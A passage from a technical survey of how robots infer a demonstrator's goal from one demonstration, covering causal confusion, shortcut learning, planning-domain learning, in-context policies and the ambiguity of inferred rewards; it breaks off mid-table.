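The version of RIR without planner scoring is a more direct test, because the vision-language model had to write a goal that worked in new scenes. It succeeded 19% of the time on the spatial tasks after one demonstration. The model had some help, including a description of the scene, but on the robot tasks it did better when the researchers removed the description. They suspect that it had been writing programs that fitted the details of the demonstrated scene too closely.

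*KnowDemo* (2026) addresses this problem by having the vision-language model use common sense to separate the conditions that a task requires from details that may vary. The system records which conclusions come from the video and which are deductions. If something seems ambiguous or inconsistent, the model checks the relevant clips again. If a critical detail remains unclear, the system stops instead of guessing.

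## Finding which features of the scene the demonstrator acted on

A vision-language model can use common sense to guess which details of a demonstration matter, but this doesn't establish which ones the demonstrator responded to. In a recording, the features a person acted on may change together with others they ignored, so a learner can mistake an ignored feature for a cause of the person's actions, an error called causal confusion.

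### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two neural networks with the same design learn to drive by behaviour cloning from the same recordings. The first receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both match the driver's actions closely in the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

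The light is a result of braking, not a reason for it. But a driver who brakes for a pedestrian keeps braking for many frames of video, and the light is on in almost all of them, so it predicts the driver's next action very well. Testing the network on new recordings doesn't reveal that the network relies on the light, because a human is driving in those too. When the network drives, nobody presses the brake first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't slow down.

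Extra information can make a learner perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang and colleagues compared driving networks with and without a record of the car's recent path, using the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network with the record predicted held-out driving data better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

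De Haan and colleagues also deliberately produced the effect in two control problems and three Atari games by showing the learner the demonstrator's previous action. With this extra input, the learner needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it.

### Choosing among candidate causes

Their remedy is to train a policy for every hypothesis about what the demonstrator responds to, then run tests to choose among them:

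1. Describe the scene as a list X of n separate variables. For the Atari games, a neural network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and its training encourages each number to capture a different aspect of the image.
2. Write each hypothesis as a list G of n ones and zeros, with a one for every variable that influences the demonstrator. Each list describes a candidate causal graph, a diagram with arrows from the influential variables to the action. There are 2ⁿ of them, or more than a billion for 30 variables.
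3. Train one network, f, to act under any hypothesis. During training, the learner draws G at random and blanks out the variables marked zero, and the network predicts the demonstrator's action from the rest. The policy for G is f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item.
4. Intervene to find the best G. The learner can run the policies and record the total reward from each run. Alternatively, it can find the situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

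The last step takes fewer than a billion trials because the method gives each variable a weight and fits the weights w to the results so far. It then samples new hypotheses G with probability P(G) ∝ exp(w · G), which favours variables that have led to good results. If policies that rely on the brake light keep crashing, the weight on the light falls.

Running the policies identified the true causes in both control problems. After tens of runs, the learner did almost as well as one that had never received the misleading variable, while a rival method needed about 1,500 runs to match it on one of the problems. Running the policies also improved performance in all three games. Asking the expert helped in the control problems but not in the games, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, an established method. The tests were artificial because the researchers added the misleading variable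 themselves, and they left realistic settings for later work.

Running the policies to compare them requires a way to score each run. Such a score already defines the task, and a robot inferring a goal by watching a cook doesn't have one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids trial runs by assuming in advance that the misleading variable is the previous action. That assumption is useful for driving, but it doesn't help a robot decide which object on a counter matters.

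### The cup and the bowl

If a bowl always stands just to the left of a cup, a robot can't tell whether a person is reaching for the cup or for the place beside the bowl. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, use this example and show with linear algebra that more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. In a simplified version, positions are in centimetres along the counter and the cup is always 20 cm to the right of the bowl. The rule

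target = w × cup + (1 − w) × (bowl + 20)

then gives the cup's exact position in every demonstration, whatever the value of w. At w = 1 the rule is "go to the cup", and at w = 0 it is "go right of the bowl". If someone moves the bowl 30 cm to the left and leaves the cup alone, the robot still reaches the cup at w = 1, but misses it by 15 cm at w = 0.5 and by 30 cm at w = 0.

Inverse planning can't separate the two goals either, because both require the same movement and the demonstration is equally efficient for both. A prior can favour the cup, since people reach for cups more often than for bare counter, but it describes people in general. Evidence about this person requires a change to the scene:

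| Intervention | Hypotheses it separates | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Move the bowl and ask for another demonstration | "Go to the cup" and "go right of the bowl" | The demonstrator |
| Put the cracker box where it blocks nothing and ask for another demonstration | "Store and cook" and "cook only" | The demonstrator |
| Switch on the brake light by hand while the road is clear | "Brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" | The driver |
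| Have the robot pursue one candidate goal in a changed scene | Any goals that lead to different results there | Someone who can judge the result |

A learner that has only a recording can do none of these things. It can wait for a demonstration in which the bowl happens to be somewhere else, but the cook's purpose may have changed too, as it would if the cook moved the bowl only when making soup. A robot could move the bowl itself and find that the cup stays where it is, but it would learn only how objects in the kitchen affect each other, not which of them guided the person's actions.

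Rearranging the objects before a demonstration starts is often the easiest of these interventions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use it in an algorithm that hides irrelevant variables from the learner and needs neither a reward nor extra questions for the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides a variable that influences the expert, and that changing the starting state lets it hide more of the variables that don't. They tested it on two simple control problems.

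### Marking the features that matter

Demonstrators can also point out the relevant features themselves. In CIVIL, a person sticks small printed cubes on the objects that matter. Each cube has a pattern that the robot's camera can locate. The person also talks while demonstrating, saying, for example, "pick up the cup". An image-segmentation model finds the objects that the person marks or mentions, and the system blacks out everything else.

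The robot first learns to reproduce the person's actions from the blacked-out images. Part of its internal description of the scene has to match the positions of the markers, while the rest can capture features that markers can't, such as whether a light is on. Another network then learns to produce the same description from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech. The system also paints the markers out of the training images so the robot doesn't learn to depend on them.

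One simulated test in *CIVIL* was to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre as well, while five alternative methods succeeded there less than 20% of the time. CIVIL also did better than both comparison methods in four tasks on a real robot arm. One task was to stir vegetables or scoop meat. In training, a tomato can was always present with the vegetables and a sauce bottle with the meat, but this was no longer so in the tests.

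Marking objects takes time that a person could spend on more demonstrations. To find out whether it is worthwhile, the researchers asked ten students to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without, in varying order:

| | CIVIL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrations in five minutes | about 9 | about 11 |
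| Demonstrations used for training | 13 | 15 |
| Success rate | over 77% | about 40% |
| Failed to pick up the cup | 15% | 48% |

The students found the markers and speech intuitive, although eight of the ten had interacted with robots before. The study is good evidence that a few annotated demonstrations can teach a robot more than a slightly larger number of ordinary ones. It doesn't show how well a robot would learn from a single novice, because the researchers pooled the students' demonstrations before training. They tested each trained robot in only nine arrangements of the objects and did not separate the benefit of markers from that of speech.

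CIVIL also depends on people to name the right objects. They may forget an essential one or mention an irrelevant one, and handling these errors is left to future work. CIVIL learns a policy rather than a goal that a planner could use, but a goal-inference system could use the same marks to choose which objects its predicates mention. For example, a mark on the cup and none on the bowl would indicate that the person was reaching for the cup.

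### Using cause and effect to find subgoals

*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) uses demonstrations to learn a different causal relation, namely what happens when objects interact. Torrey's learner builds its causal knowledge from the demonstrations, whereas a person had to write CERIL's by hand.

When the learner sees a new kind of interaction, it assumes that the interaction caused any object that appeared at that moment, and any signal of success or failure. If the same interaction later occurs without the effect, it drops the hypothesis. In the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character called Joe must fetch a key and leave by a door, it learns two useful rules from one demonstration:

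- Joe reaches the key → the door can open.
- Joe reaches the door that can open → success.

The learner finds subgoals by working backwards from success. Joe has to reach a door that can open, but no door can open yet, so the learner looks for something that would change that and finds the key. It then practises each subgoal by trial and error, rewarding itself for getting closer. It also learns from practice what to avoid, such as a rolling skull, which Joe never touches in a successful demonstration.

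In a simple taxi game, learners with one demonstration needed about 2% as much practice time as learners that had the correct subtasks but learned by imitation. Torrey attributes most of the gain to the rewards for progress, which the learner can calculate only because its subgoals are known. In a courier game, some learners found strategies that the demonstration hadn't shown. *Montezuma's Revenge* was harder, and learners needed about 25 million actions to reach a 90% success rate.

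Torrey's learner doesn't have to infer what the demonstrator wanted, because the game signals success. If it received such a signal when the bowl was on the stove, nothing would lead it to store the cracker box unless that helped get the bowl there. It also starts with a list of objects, events and regions. It can't represent an effect that occurs only under certain conditions, because it drops a rule after one exception.

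### Whether more data solves the problem

One could object that a large and varied set of demonstrations should break misleading links without all this effort, since in a million recordings some bowls will stand to the right of the cup. The best evidence on this comes from vision-language-action models, which are trained by large-scale behaviour cloning to produce robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. Because the instruction names the object, it is easy to check whether the robot acts on the right one.

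Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets, contains more than a million recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. Xing and colleagues attribute this to how the collection was assembled. Each laboratory recorded a few tasks in its own surroundings, so the background or camera angle can indicate the task.

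They measure this link on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or camera angles in common, it is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and angles within the two datasets, in bits. If each has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle reveals the task exactly. If each has four tasks and four angles, all equally common and freely combined, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. Adding more recordings of the same kind changes nothing.

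Variety can even hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, success in new combinations fell to zero. A small amount of well-chosen data worked much better. They trained a robot on two objects, each filmed from a different angle, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials when they swapped the angles. Adding recordings of a third object from both angles raised the success rate to 75%.

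Tests from 2026 show that the problem persists in newer models. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did, because the scene was usually enough to identify the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues gave models new instructions in familiar scenes. One model, π0.5, carried out the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. In one set of tasks, removing the old task's object raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%. But a model can still reach for an object that is no longer there, as one did for a bottle of salad dressing in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025).

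In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to moving the bowl. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in 42 of 200 trials.

Zhang and colleagues then intervened on π0.5. An instruction can affect the arm through the image, by picking out the named object, or directly, by triggering a familiar movement. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. In familiar scenes, locating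 the object and repeating a learned movement take the arm to the same place, so success there can't show which one the model is doing.

However, *π0.7* (2026) reports that a newer model can follow instructions that contradict its training data, such as moving food from the microwave to the fridge when the data showed only the reverse. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra put a mug in a microwave in 94.8% of trials before anyone corrected it, in versions of the task that were especially hard for π0.5. But these versions changed the camera angle and the robot's starting position, not which object mattered.

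Training data also seems to matter more than model size when several misleading features are present at once. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examined 194 models that interpret images but don't control robots. Larger models did better overall (a correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no relation to performance in those cases (0.05). More training data still helped (0.41), and carefully selected data helped more than unfiltered data.

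In some cases, no amount of data can help. Guo and colleagues studied a small network that learns to correct a robot's actions from the moments when a human operator takes over. The network predicts the difference between the operator's action and the robot's. They prove that if the network also receives the robot's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however many corrections it's trained on. In a simulated task of sticking a pad onto a target, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own, 40% with that network and 95% with one that didn't receive the robot's action.

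Large datasets can therefore reduce causal confusion when they vary the right features independently. For a robot with only one demonstration, they mainly provide a better prior over goals. Most people who reach for a place beside a bowl want the cup there, but someone laying a table may want the cup to the right of the bowl wherever the bowl is. Other people's demonstrations can show how common each goal is, but the robot still has to find out which one this person has.

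## Turning an inferred goal into a plan for a new scene

Even a robot that knows which objects mattered to the demonstrator has to find their counterparts in the next kitchen and work out how to get them where they should go. The handover from goal to action has five stages:

1. Ground the goal, which means tying each object it names to a particular object in the new scene.
2. Build a planning problem, which lists the objects, the predicates that are true at the start and the goal.
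3. Search for steps that lead from the start to the goal.
4. Find movements the robot can make for each step.
5. Carry them out, check the results and plan again if something has gone wrong.

CERIL's disk-drive task illustrates the first four, because the robot had to handle different drives in different slots, using arms unlike a person's.

### Which drive is which

The recording software might label an object in a demonstration drive-1, but the drives on the robot's table have no labels. Asking the user to label everything in each new scene would be tedious, so CERIL automatically matches the objects in the demonstration to those in the new scene. Katz designed the matching on the assumption that colour, shape and the way things contain or rest on one another matter more than position.

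CERIL stores each scene as a tree of parts. The dock contains several modules, and each module contains a slot, a light and a switch. A drive in a slot is a child of that slot. The matching procedure compares the tree from the demonstration with the tree from the new scene, starting with the simplest parts, which it scores for similarity in shape and colour. At the next level up, it matches the parts of one object to the parts of another by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a weighted bipartite matching problem. The total becomes the similarity score for the two larger objects, and the procedure repeats at the next level.

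In a simplified version, two modules get one point if their lights match and one point if their slots are both full or both empty:

| | New module A: drive, light off | New module B: drive, red light |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated module 1: drive, red light | 1 | 2 |
| Demonstrated module 2: empty slot, light off | 1 | 0 |

Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B scores 1, while pairing 1 with B and 2 with A scores 3. CERIL would therefore choose the second pairing and substitute the drive in module B for drive-1 throughout the inferred intentions. The new scene can contain extra objects, but it needs a counterpart for everything the demonstrator handled, so a robot that has seen someone replace a faulty drive with a spare can't do the same if there is no spare.

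One demonstration may not show why the person chose a particular object, but the matching rule assumes a reason. If the person was removing the leftmost drive and its light happened to be red, CERIL would still look for a red light. It also compares only the two starting scenes, so a light that turns red halfway through the demonstration has no effect on the match. Rational Inverse Reasoning needs no separate matching step, because its programs select objects by description, but the description can also rely on the wrong property.

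### From intentions to movements

CERIL's planner starts from intentions instead of a list of end conditions. It uses a hierarchical task network, the kind of recipe library used to generate the Monroe corpus. The planner replaces each intention with the smaller intentions in one of its recipes, and repeats this until only actions the robot can perform remain.

The right recipe can depend on the state of the scene. For example, a robot with a free gripper can just press a switch to set it, but one that is holding a drive may have to put the drive down first. The planner simulates the effects of each recipe as it goes. If a step is impossible, it backtracks to an earlier choice and tries a different recipe. If CERIL has inferred several explanations, it tries them in an arbitrary order until one leads to a plan. This is harmless when they all produce the same behaviour, as they did in Katz's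 trials, but how easily a robot can carry out an intention is not evidence of whether the demonstrator had it.

At the lowest level, the planner calls a motion planner, which looks for joint angles that bring the gripper to its target without hitting anything. The demonstration contains no joint angles to copy, because people recorded their demonstrations in a virtual tabletop where the demonstrator has a left and a right hand but no arms.

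The most complicated skill CERIL learned was to swap two drives, one beside a red light and the other beside a green one. The demonstrator took out one drive with each hand and put each into the other's slot. Baxter's left arm had trouble reaching the slots, so when the planner tried to use it, the motion planner failed and the planner backtracked. It eventually found another way:

1. The right gripper takes out the first drive and passes it to the left gripper.
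2. The left gripper puts the first drive on top of the dock.
3. The right gripper moves the second drive into the first drive's old slot.
4. The left gripper passes the first drive back to the right gripper, which puts it into the second drive's old slot.

The demonstrator never passed a drive from hand to hand or put one on top of the dock. The planner could do so because CERIL had inferred a general intention that more than one recipe could carry out. If CERIL had inferred only "take out this drive with the left hand", the planner would have had no alternative. The planner still only combined recipes that Katz had written, and it would have failed if none of them had allowed for an arm that couldn't reach.

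### Checking the plan as it runs

A correct plan can still fail during execution. In CERIL's trials, a jammed drive and a dropped one each ended an attempt. *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania system that checks its progress. Each step has conditions that must hold throughout, such as the gripper still holding the lid, and effects that should be true at the end. If either check fails, the system works out which predicates are now true and replans from there, which takes less than a tenth of a second. It also varies the grasp or placement within the range shown in the demonstrations, because the same movement would probably fail again.

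Shao and colleagues tested this on 12 short tasks in a simulated kitchen, with ten trials of each. The robot succeeded in 85% of trials with the checks and 65% without them. The difference was largest for moving an object from a cabinet to the counter, where success fell from 100% to 40% without the checks. They also interfered with a real robot arm while it was putting a banana on a plate. The robot made a new plan when they closed a lid, but it didn't need one when they moved the plate, because it had learned the movement relative to the plate.

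An earlier system, *GOALNET* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), repeatedly updates the goal as well as the plan. It uses a trained neural network to predict which predicate to make true next and which to make false, based on a written instruction, the current scene and the network's earlier predictions. A planner finds actions that bring about these changes, and the network then makes its next prediction from the resulting scene. If the instruction is to fill a mug with water, for example, the network predicts in turn that the robot should be holding the mug, that the robot should be near the sink, that the mug should be in the sink and that the tap should be on. The process stops when the network predicts no further changes or after 30 rounds.

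The data came from 1,117 crowdsourced demonstrations with instructions, set in a simulated kitchen and living room. GoalNet reached the goal in 55.8% of test cases, compared with 37.0% for an earlier system that relied on hand-written rules. Training with a simplified simulator instead of the full planner was 13 times faster but lowered the success rate to 46.8%. Without its record of earlier predictions, that version succeeded in only 15.9% of cases and made mistakes such as turning on the tap with no mug underneath.

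GoalNet learned from every change the demonstrators made, so it treated being near the sink as a goal, just like having the mug in the sink. It also predicted only one stage at a time, so nobody could read the complete goal before the robot started. Like CERIL, it needed a person to write the planning domain.

### Where the planning domain comes from

Three recent systems build most of the planning domain from demonstrations. In *PDDL-ART*, a vision-language model writes the domain. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose predicates and demonstrations to test them. SymSkill derives its predicates mainly from where objects come to rest.

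| System | What a person supplies | What the system produces |
|---|---|---|
| *PDDL-ART* | One demonstration with images and object positions, a description of the task and names for the available actions | Predicates, preconditions, effects, the starting state and the goal |
| UniPred (Wang and colleagues) | 20 demonstrations per real-world task family, divided into actions, plus the goal predicates and some of the skills | More predicates, a way to recognise them in images, preconditions, effects and the remaining skills |
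| SymSkill (Shao and colleagues) | Five to ten demonstrations per task, or about five minutes of play, with object positions and types | Predicates, preconditions, effects and movements |

*PDDL-ART* takes its name from the Planning Domain Definition Language, the standard format for classical planners. The model's first draft often contains errors, so the system tests it in two stages. First, it checks the syntax, runs a planner to see whether the goal is achievable, and compares the starting state and the plan with the demonstration's first image and the task description. It then executes the plan in simulation. For each action, it finds the matching part of the demonstration and checks whether the preconditions and effects have the same truth values there as in the simulation. If any differ, the model revises the domain.

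One task was to change an engine's oil, which involves unscrewing a cap, pouring in the oil and screwing the cap back on. The cap is fastened at both the start and the end, so a planner whose only goal is a fastened cap will return an empty plan. The model may need to invent a predicate that records whether anyone has opened the cap. In ten trials, none of the model's first drafts produced a correct plan, and three produced an empty one. After both stages of correction, nine of the ten plans were correct.

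Across six simulated tasks, the full system produced a correct plan in 93.3% of trials, compared with 78.3% for the best vision-language model that wrote plans directly. With only the first stage of correction, the system scored 76.7%, so its advantage depended on executing the plan and comparing it with the demonstration. But the finished domain covers only what the demonstration required. If the cook never had to push anything aside, the domain may contain no action for doing so, and the planner could not plan to move an obstacle in a new kitchen.

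UniPred learns predicates from how actions change them. A language model first proposes a pattern, for example that a predicate becomes false when the robot picks something up, becomes true when it puts something down, and otherwise stays the same. The system then trains a neural network to assign truth values that fit the pattern to the scenes before and after each action. A predicate with this pattern will probably mean something like "the hand is empty", although nobody has labelled any scene that way. If the pattern is wrong, no assignment will fit all the demonstrations well. The system sends the language model a score from 0 to 100 for the fit, and the model proposes another pattern.

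UniPred then selects the predicates that best help a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans without a long search. It also considers combinations of predicates, such as "no toy is on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes the table. No single action is guaranteed to make this condition true, because picking up a toy clears the table only if it is the last one there. The system therefore uses the positions of the individual toys to work out whether the condition holds.

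Given photographs of real scenes, UniPred produced a correct plan in 92% of new table-cleaning tasks and 98% of new tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. Some of these tasks had three toys or target objects, although the demonstrations never had more than two. Another system, Pix2Pred, has a vision-language model judge directly whether each predicate is true. Even when the researchers supplied the right predicates, it succeeded in only 33% of the new cleaning tasks and 18% of the new retrieval tasks. So even with the right predicates, judging whether they are true in a cluttered scene can be a serious problem. The experiment used GPT-4o, but newer models may judge scenes better.

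Wang and colleagues tested UniPred on a physical robot, giving 1 point for success on the first attempt, half a point on the second and a third of a point on the third. It averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. When a person chose each skill for the robot instead, the scores were 0.87 and 0.95, so some of the failures came from perception or movement rather than planning.

SymSkill first divides a recording at the moments when objects start and stop moving. A vision-language model then identifies what each object is moving towards. A predicate such as "the lid is in the rack" is true when the lid's position relative to the rack is close to those in the demonstrations. The system takes an action's preconditions to be everything that was true before every recorded use of it, and its effects to be the changes that occurred every time.

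From about five minutes of play, SymSkill learned that the lid must be in the rack before the robot can take anything out of a pan. But it also learned that an object on a red plate must be in a particular position relative to a white plate before the robot can pick it up. This had been true in every recording, but it doesn't affect whether the robot can grasp the object. This is another form of causal confusion, here in the planning domain instead of the goal. The planner might rearrange the plates unnecessarily or fail to find a plan. One demonstration with the plates in different positions would remove the false precondition. With only one demonstration of an action, the same method would treat every predicate that was true beforehand as a precondition.

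None of the three systems has to infer a hidden goal like the cook's. The task description for *PDDL-ART* includes what counts as success, and Wang and colleagues supply the goal predicates. For its short tasks, SymSkill uses the scene at the end of most demonstrations as the goal. For a longer, multi-step task, Shao and colleagues set the goal by hand. Combining these systems with inverse planning would rely on the learned domain twice, first to infer the goal and then to pursue it. A false precondition could make the demonstrator's unnecessary actions look necessary, and so hide evidence of what the person wanted.

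### Giving the demonstration to a policy

Another approach gives the demonstration to a large neural network as part of its input, and the network directly produces movements for the robot, without an explicit goal or planning domain. This is in-context learning, which is also how a language model can pick up a new task from an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) did this with recordings of a robot's own movements and argued that they implicitly convey the task and the objects involved.

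In August 2026, Skild AI's *Introducing S1* described a model that can follow a video of a person. During training, a demonstration is the only indication of the task, and it may come from a different scene, camera angle or body. To predict the robot's actions, the model must therefore infer which parts of the demonstration carry over. S1 carried out tasks of up to ten minutes that were not in its training data, including potting a plant and cooking a pancake. The robot began potting the plant on its own 11 minutes after the start of the recording.

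To measure the value of the video, Skild AI trained another model on the same 100,000 hours of data but gave it instructions in words. On new tasks, S1 completed 66% of steps and the other model 9%. These figures are for steps rather than whole tasks, because people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If failures were independent and nobody helped, a robot with a 66% success rate per step would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time.

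Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. The developers had not trained the model specifically to learn from demonstrations in its input. The model could also combine two separate demonstrations, one of unzipping a pouch and the next of taking out the money, and supply the movements in between.

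Some evidence suggests that these models respond to the purpose of a demonstration. In one video, a person waters a plant with a watering can, and S1, which has no can, uses a cup of water. In another, a person fills a glass, and S1 only tops up the glass in its own scene because it is already nearly full. Skild AI concludes that the model treats a demonstration as specifying a goal instead of a path. However, these are individual examples, and the company does not report how often S1 makes such adjustments.

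In tests with rearranged scenes, S1 still performed well when the objects were in different places from those in the video, or when other objects with the same use replaced them. But its performance fell significantly when the new layout required the opposite arm for half of the actions. CERIL solved a similar problem in the drive swap, where a planner could look for another sequence of actions. Skild AI points out that a user can record a new demonstration to suit the new conditions, but then the user has to notice the problem and find the solution.

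Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, argue that most methods of this kind don't explicitly represent the demonstrator's intention, which causes problems when the same actions fit several objectives, so they add visual reasoning to the demonstrations in the prompt. The training data would influence what a policy trained like S1 does with the cracker box. If the data often pairs a video of someone moving an obstacle with a robot that leaves the same object alone when it isn't in the way, the policy could learn to move the object only when it is in the way. If the robot moves the object in both cases, the data wouldn't teach the policy that distinction.

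### Reading and correcting the goal

In-context policies have an advantage when a task calls for a new kind of movement. S1 can attempt to flip a pancake after watching a video, while a planner needs an action for flipping and predicates that describe its effects. Planners do better when the robot only has to combine known actions in a new way. No shared test shows how much each advantage matters. Katz's library covered all of CERIL's tasks, while S1 attempted tasks that were new to it.

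Explicit goals are easier to check. If the learner returns in_storage(cracker_box) and on_stove(bowl), someone who knows the notation can see before the robot moves that it will put the box away, and can delete the first predicate if that is wrong. CERIL can also justify an action by tracing it back to the intention that caused it. Many chains of causes may justify the same action, so Katz uses a parsimony rule to select a few that a person can follow.

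Learned planning domains make this harder. UniPred, for example, gives predicates names such as P_toy_table_0, so a person has to work out what each predicate means from the scenes in which it is true. If a plan fails, the cause could be the predicate, the perception system or the action's preconditions. A readable goal helps a person check what the robot will do only if that person understands its predicates correctly.

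An in-context policy has no written goal to edit, so a user corrects it by changing the demonstration or recording another one. To tell the robot that storing the box was unnecessary, the person might show the task again with the box out of the way, then test whether the policy leaves it alone. Some unexpected behaviour is helpful. After a single training step on examples of putting a block in a bowl, GEN-1.5 removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, which none of the examples had shown. But versions that Generalist AI had trained only to put one block in one bowl sometimes also sorted several blocks by colour, and users had no list of predicates to check for this behaviour beforehand.

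The two approaches could work together. Wang and colleagues note that large robot policies can serve as general-purpose skills alongside a motion planner. In the drive swap, a planner could choose which arm to use and where to put the first drive, while a policy handled the grasping and insertion. A person could read and correct the goal without specifying every movement. The planner would still need a description of what each skill requires and a way to detect when it has succeeded.

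## Why one demonstration fits many goals

A person can review an inferred goal and remove mistakes, but a learner on its own often can't detect them, because a wrong goal may explain the demonstration as well as the right one. Researchers call a goal identifiable if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from the alternatives. Demonstrations in a few more kitchens rule out some alternatives, but others fit any number of demonstrations, and the learner can exclude those only by making assumptions about the demonstrator.

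### Counting the candidates

Suppose six predicates have become true by the end of a demonstration: the bowl is on the stove, the cracker box is in storage, the bowl's path is clear, the stove is on, the soup is hot and the cupboard door is shut. The person may have wanted any one or more of these, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible goals, all satisfied by the final scene. Each of the 57 goals with more than one predicate also has a version that requires the order in which the person did things, which brings the total to 120.

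A second demonstration helps if it ends differently. If the box is still on the counter at the end, the learner can discard every combination that includes in_storage(cracker_box), which leaves 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the original 63. In general, if k predicates are true at the end of every demonstration, 2ᵏ − 1 combinations remain. As long as the demonstrator succeeds, those k include every predicate in the true goal. Every successful demonstration by a person who wants the box in storage and the bowl on the stove therefore also satisfies the cook-only goal. A learner that checks only whether the final scene satisfies each goal can eliminate predicates but cannot confirm that any of the remaining ones are part of the goal.

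### Means and ends

Goals also come at different levels. The person may have wanted only to put the bowl on the stove, or to heat the soup, or to feed somebody. All three goals fit the same recording, but they lead to different actions in a kitchen with a broken stove and a working microwave. A robot with the goal on_stove(bowl) leaves the bowl on the cold stove, one with the goal of heating the soup uses the microwave, and one with the goal of feeding somebody could make a sandwich. CERIL explains a demonstration by the highest-level intentions in its library, so the level it reaches depends on which intentions the library's author included.

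*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports that common methods of learning rewards confuse means with ends. They tend to give a high reward to states that a person expects to lead to good things, even if the states themselves bring none. The paper constructs a simple example in which even slight confusion leads to very bad results by the person's own standards. A kitchen robot rewarded for every minute the bowl is on the stove has a reason to leave it there after the soup has boiled away.

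### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers have worked out exactly how ambiguous it is to infer a reward function from a demonstration. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. Whatever a person does, the total is zero, so every policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof for rewards that depend only on the state. In every state s, the demonstrated action must lead to states that are on average at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

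Σ P(s′ | s, demonstrated action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, other action) × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the total future reward that the policy earns from state s′. If all rewards are zero, V is also zero, and the two sides are equal.

Less trivial rivals come from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied as a way to help machines learn faster. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

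R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ says how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of waiting. Over a whole run, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The total reward of every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the same runs remain optimal.

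For example, suppose the person earns 10 when the bowl reaches the stove, which ends the task, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Let the potential be 5 while the box is in storage and the task is unfinished, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the cost of effort, the rewards for the two steps are:

| Behaviour | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Store the box, then cook | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
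| Push the box aside, then cook | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The shaped reward function gives 5 for storing the box and subtracts the same 5 from the reward for cooking, so it predicts the same behaviour as the unshaped one. Yet anyone who read the shaped rewards would conclude that the person values having the box in storage.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping is the only safe addition to the reward unless one knows more about the environment. Without discounting, the intuition is that the additions around any loop must sum to zero (Brown University slides, 2024). Otherwise a robot could collect endless reward by carrying the box in and out of storage.

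### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function would make no difference to each kind of data, even if the learner had an unlimited amount of it. Some of their results are:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
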